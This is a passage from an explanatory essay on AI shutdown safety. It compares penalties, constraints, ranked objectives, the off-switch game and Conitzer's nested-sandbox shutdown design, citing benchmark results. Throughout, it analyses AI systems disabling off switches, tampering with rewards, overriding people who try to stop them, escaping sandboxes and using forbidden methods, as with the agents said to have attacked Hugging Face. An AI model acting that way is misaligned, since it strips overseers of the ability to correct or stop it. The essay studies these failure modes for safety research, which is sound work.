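Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose each press of the button has a cost of 1, the limit is an average of 0.2 presses per episode, and η is 10. For simplicity, assume the robot adopts the best policy in every round. At first λ is zero and the robot always presses, so λ rises by 8 a round. After nine rounds it reaches 72, which is above 67.5, so the robot stops. Now λ falls by 2 a round until it reaches 66, when the robot presses again and λ jumps to 74. From then on the robot disables its off switch in one round out of five, which meets the limit exactly.

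When K is zero, λ can rise but never fall. It reaches 70 after seven rounds, and the robot never presses the button again. This works well here because leaving the button alone is easy.

A ban removes an action altogether, so if the program doesn't let the robot step onto the button, no reward can make it do so. But suppose the warehouse also contained a crate that the robot could push onto the button by walking ten steps further. Disabling the halt that way would still gain 57.5 points. The prohibitions in Hamilton's drone story had the same weakness, and so did GenProg's processor limit, which a program could satisfy by sleeping for ever. A designer can rule out the crate route by constraining the outcome instead, with a rule that the halt must always work, but then something has to detect whether it does.

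Under a strict ranking, the robot compares policies by the most important aim and considers the next aim only to break ties. If keeping the halt working comes first, the robot won't tamper with it, whether tampering would gain 67.5 points or a million. But nothing lower in the ranking can outweigh even a tiny improvement in the top aim. If every inspection of the wiring reduced the chance of failure by one in a billion, the robot might inspect the wiring for ever and never reach its goal.

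Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that a weighted sum of aims is valid only if designers can measure the aims and compare them on one scale, the aims are stable across contexts, and trading one for another is legitimate. An off switch fails the last condition, because the robot's owner doesn't want the robot to disable the switch in exchange for faster deliveries. Zhou and colleagues add that whether a requirement is a preference or a hard constraint can depend on the context, so a designer can't always decide which it is in advance.

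### Training with and without a constraint

In one of the 2017 gridworlds, a robot has to cross an island to a goal without touching the water, which breaks the robot and ends the episode. At each step the robot observes its distance from the nearest water, and Leike and colleagues wanted it to keep this distance above zero even while it was learning. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could handle a side constraint, so both ignored the distance they were given.

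Entering the water could not raise a robot's score, since a broken robot misses the 50 points at the goal. The robots entered it because they were learning from experience, and without a constraint built into the learning rule, that experience had to include being broken by water. The case is therefore evidence about safety during training, not about an incentive to break rules.

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) is a common set of tasks for constrained learning, in which simulated robots receive a reward for the task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. Other researchers later extended it as Safety-Gymnasium. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced a faster benchmark of the same kind, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They allowed an average cost of 25 per episode and trained each algorithm for 500 million steps.

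The table compares three versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the easiest level of three tasks. One version ignores cost, one subtracts one point of reward per unit of cost, and one adjusts the penalty with a Lagrange multiplier.

| Task | No constraint | Fixed penalty | Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | Reward 36.6, cost 100.4 | Reward 27.1, cost 10.2 | Reward 34.3, cost 24.9 |
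| Push a block among hazards | Reward 64.5, cost 227.7 | Reward 26.9, cost 150.8 | Reward 26.6, cost 17.6 |
| Run below a speed limit | Reward 5,376, cost 1,153 | Reward 2,221, cost 1.0 | Reward 2,443, cost 12.0 |

The same fixed penalty was much stricter than necessary for the runner and much too weak for the block-pusher, which finished at six times the limit. The unconstrained version stayed within the limit in 3 of the 24 combinations of task and level, the fixed penalty in 12 and the multiplier in 23. Constraints therefore make a large difference to behaviour that a program can measure.

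Side constraints don't always reduce performance much. In one example of the goal-reaching task, an unconstrained robot cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained one went round most of them and reached 31. The multiplier method lost more than half of the reward in the block-pushing task, but another constrained algorithm, FOCOPS, earned 64.3 there at a cost of 24.4, which is almost the unconstrained reward with about a tenth of the cost. But on the hardest version of a walking task, where a six-legged robot has to keep four feet off the ground, the multiplier method stayed within the limit and earned no reward.

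On the hardest goal-reaching level, a constrained algorithm called P3O earned a reward of 56.0 while staying within the limit, but unconstrained PPO earned only 25.7. Constraints only remove policies from the set available, so the best unconstrained policy would earn at least 56.0, and PPO fell far short of it. PPO's reward therefore reflects the policy that training found, which may earn much less than the objective allows.

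The final costs also don't show what happened during training. In the running task, all four constrained algorithms that Tomilin and colleagues tracked finished below the limit, but three had gone over it earlier. The off-switch robot also breaks its limit early on, pressing the button for nine rounds before the penalty is large enough to stop it. This does no harm in a simulator, but a machine that learns while it works could disable a real off switch in an early round.

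Multipliers have a worse record elsewhere. In the training curves of *SteinGate* (2026), two multiplier methods favoured reward and stayed above the cost limit for long periods. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to the limit itself, because a positive limit permits some unsafe events and a robot working near people can't be allowed an average number of collisions. They set the limit at zero and measured how many episodes passed without any violation. These are their results for a hard version of the goal-reaching task:

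| Method | Episodes with no violation | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| CPO, which only reduces cost when over the limit | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| SB-TRPO, which aims for a set share of the possible cost reduction at each step | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |

CPO was the safest of the three but did the task so badly that its reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues' own method kept most of the reward, but nearly a third of its episodes contained a violation. None of the 11 methods they compared reached 90% on this task. On an easier task, which limited a hopping robot's speed, several methods had no unsafe episodes.

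A multiplier is hard to tune at a limit of zero because it can never fall. Wagner and colleagues note that a small multiplier permits unsafe behaviour and a large one can make the policy permanently overcautious. But when they raised the limit to 15, the other methods used up the allowance. On the easier tasks, these methods became much less safe and earned little extra reward.

The simulator computes the costs in these experiments from hazards, speed and posture, and the robots can't interfere with the calculation. A system that could change its own cost readings would have another way to satisfy the limit, which the experiments don't test.

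### Safeguard terms and the right objective

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the 2019 argument about the coffee robot, LeCun said that dangerous behaviour was "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". He compared a machine without such terms to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. He argued that societies already use laws to correct the objectives of people and companies, and that machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without reprogramming it.

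LeCun has since proposed objective-driven AI, an architecture in which a machine plans its actions to satisfy built-in "guardrail" objectives as well as its task. The protection a guardrail gives depends on how the planner combines it with the task. If the planner adds the two, the guardrail is a penalty, and a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. If the planner rejects every plan that breaks the guardrail, the guardrail is a constraint, but only on the consequences that the planner can predict.

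LeCun's comparison with the law has the same ambiguity. A fine is a penalty, so a company that earns more by breaking the law than it pays in fines has a financial reason to break it. Brakes, by contrast, act on the car directly, whatever the driver would gain by not stopping, so they are more like an off switch wired into the power supply than a term in an objective.

Russell replied that nobody could work out the right objective in advance and put it into the machine. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said that there are too many caveats to add them all to an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

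Russell's example of Facebook, which dropped its clickthrough objective, partly supports both him and LeCun. Capable engineers deployed a bad objective on a platform that reached billions of people, and they later replaced it. But the recommendation system had no way to stop them, so the example doesn't show whether corrections would work on a system that can resist. Russell's other example, fossil-fuel companies, is closer to that case. He described them as profit-maximising machines that foresaw global warming decades ahead and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. However, these companies had lawyers, lobbyists and money, so the example applies only to AI systems with comparable influence.

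Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, support Russell's side with the general argument that it is practically impossible to turn everything a developer intends into a formal objective. Even a perfect objective would not produce a perfect model, because models have limited capacity, training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best solution. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems.

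This is a strong argument against trying to write down everything people care about, but a designer who wants only to keep an off switch working doesn't have to define kindness or fairness. The point about training still applies, since a model trained on a correct rule about the switch may learn only an approximation of it.

Designers can also avoid writing the rule by hand. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), programs learned a safety constraint from preferences between examples of behaviour and then trained robots to satisfy it. With the paper's own method, unsafe behaviour, as measured by the real constraint, ended just below the limit, about where it ended for a robot trained on that constraint directly. A comparison method, PPO-BT, also earned a high reward and satisfied its learned constraint, but that constraint wrongly permitted unsafe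 behaviour, which was consistently over the real limit.

In the 2019 debate, LeCun suggested that if people could build machines clever enough to foil attempts to set their objectives, they could also build equally powerful machines to set those objectives. He compared this to a method in which one network is trained to evaluate another's output. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the debate, answered that such evaluators tend to be biased, and that optimising against a fixed one doesn't work.

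Bengio also thought the two sides differed over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the objective in time, while Russell would not be when the stakes were existential. Bengio also worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave people less time to react. The experiments in *CRAX* add a technical reason not to rely on late corrections. When Tomilin and colleagues trained a simulated arm without a constraint and added one halfway through, every constrained algorithm they tried except FOCOPS finished over the limit on the hardest level. The same procedure helped in a walking task, so adding a constraint late can work but is not reliable.

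### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell instead proposes building machines that are uncertain about their objective and treat people's decisions as evidence about it. He and his colleagues formalised this as the off-switch game, in which a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person, who can approve the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the person valuing the action at +10 and a 40% chance to −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows which case it is, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person approves the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working, even without a penalty or ban on disabling it.

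People make mistakes, however. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good and e the chance that the person makes the wrong decision. The expected values are:

- act at once: 10p − 10(1 − p)
- wait: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

Waiting is better only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot (e < 1 − p). If the robot is 60% sure, it should wait for anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but if it is 95% sure, the person must err less than 5% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even if the person never errs.

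The main weakness is therefore that the robot's incentive to let people stop it shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. A robot that has wrongly concluded that people love the action will override the person who tries to stop it. A coffee robot that overrates its own reliability has the same problem, because it sets b, the value of human correction, too low.

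Giving the person more information doesn't always help either. Nayebi cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues for a version of the game in which the robot and the person each see only part of the situation. In that version, telling the person more, or the robot less, can make the robot less inclined to wait. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, raises a more practical difficulty with any approach that leaves shutdown to people. They have to recognise when an AI should be off and then switch it off, although they may be tempted to keep it running for the benefits.

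### No preference about how long to run

Thornley, the philosopher whose shutdown theorem Clark cites, proposes agents with incomplete preferences, which hold only between runs of the same length. In an hour-long run, such an agent would rather deliver five coffees than four, but it has no preference between an hour-long run and a ten-minute one.

In the coffee problem, disabling the switch changes how likely the robot is to have a long run, but this agent gives that likelihood no weight. Disabling the switch also takes c in time and energy, so the robot delivers a little less in a run of any given length. That gives the agent a reason to leave the switch alone, however many coffees it could deliver by staying on. A patient optimiser with an ordinary objective would disable the switch even if doing so took many times c.

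The protection depends on c, the amount the agent loses by tampering. When c is zero, an agent with no preference about shutdown may or may not tamper, like the neutral gridworld agent that pressed the delay button half of the time. Developers also have to train agents to have these unusual preferences. Cullen and colleagues came close to doing so in gridworlds, but that is limited evidence about an agent with many more ways to affect its own shutdown.

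### Ranked safety values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single objective with five ranked ones. "Corrigible" means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. From most to least important, Nayebi's agent should:

1. wait for human approval
2. keep the off switch accessible
3. tell the truth
4. avoid actions with large or irreversible effects
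5. do its task

Nayebi first proves that a single reward can't guarantee corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can replace its reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward, and some catastrophic states earn a positive reward. An agent that maximises reward then has reasons to tamper with the reward and to resist shutdown.

His solution is also a weighted sum, but it behaves like a ranking because the task reward is bounded and the gaps between the weights are large. For example, let the task reward lie between −10 and 10, and let the five weights be 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. An agent that waits for approval scores 43 on the top value, and one that acts without approval scores −43, a loss of 86. Acting can't gain anything on the second value, because waiting leaves the switch accessible. It could gain at most 44 from truthfulness,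 21 from caution and 20 from the task, and the total of 85 is too small to make up for the loss. If the task reward ranged from −11 to 11, the possible gain would be 87, and acting without approval could score higher than waiting.

A ranking of this kind is therefore a penalty that is always large enough if the designer's bound is correct and the agent keeps the same objective. Nayebi accepts that an attacker could overwrite the five values, and proves that no program can decide, for every modified agent, whether it will ever misbehave. Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, though.

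The guarantee holds for single decisions but covers hardly any agent that plans ahead over a long task. Nayebi's theorem for repeated decisions requires each safety margin, such as the one point between 85 and 86, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor and the task weight is multiplied by its bound. One of these margins is always smaller than the fourth-largest weight, and the sum is always more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with a discount factor that low values a reward two steps away at no more than about 1% of an immediate one, whereas the gridworld programs used a discount factor of 0.99.

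Nayebi himself emphasises a different difficulty, which is measuring obedience, truthfulness and impact accurately. He suggests using existing tests for language models, but says extending them to agents that use tools for hours will need richer data. He also shows that an agent can be perfectly corrigible and still do more harm than good if the people overseeing it make bad decisions.

According to a September 2026 report in THE Journal, Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct uses ordinary language to rank human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It also requires Microsoft's models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This rule covers cases like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, some of whose tasks were impossible by permitted methods. Such an agent should report failure even if a forbidden method would certainly succeed. Microsoft had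 not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of its effect. In Lee and colleagues' tests, many models read a rule in a document, wrote it down and then broke it, so models may not follow a written ranking either.

### Shutdown as the main goal

Conitzer discusses an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down and which pursues its task only if it can't achieve that goal. Earlier work by Martin and colleagues and by Goldstein and Robinson explored the same idea. This design changes the gain condition directly, because disabling the off switch would lower the AI's score.

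An AI that switched itself off immediately would be useless, so Conitzer places it inside two sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. An AI with modest abilities can't reach the button and does its task instead. One with dangerous abilities breaks out of the inner sandbox, presses the button and stops. For example, developers worried about an AI gaining unrestricted web access could give it the address of a page that shuts it down as soon as it visits.

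The proposal removes the AI's incentive to resist the off switch but gives it an incentive to break out of containment. Its main weakness is that the developers have to anticipate every dangerous ability and make sure that each one lets the AI open the inner sandbox. If they overlook one, such as a talent for manipulating people, an AI with that ability could still be unable to reach the button and might use the ability to get itself shut down in some other way. Conitzer mentions an AI that makes major changes to the world so that its shutdown plan can't fail, or that creates other AIs to make sure it stays off.

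An AI might also not pursue the goals in the intended order. A language model trained to complete every objective it receives might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task. People could also come to depend on an AI and then lose it when it gets access to its shutdown button and shuts itself down.

Conitzer lists the assumptions a proof of safety would need. Abilities must grow gradually enough for developers to test an AI that can reach the button before they build a dangerous one. That AI must press the button at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. The last assumption depends entirely on people. A company whose AI keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. If it does this often enough, it will eventually have a dangerous AI that can't reach the button.
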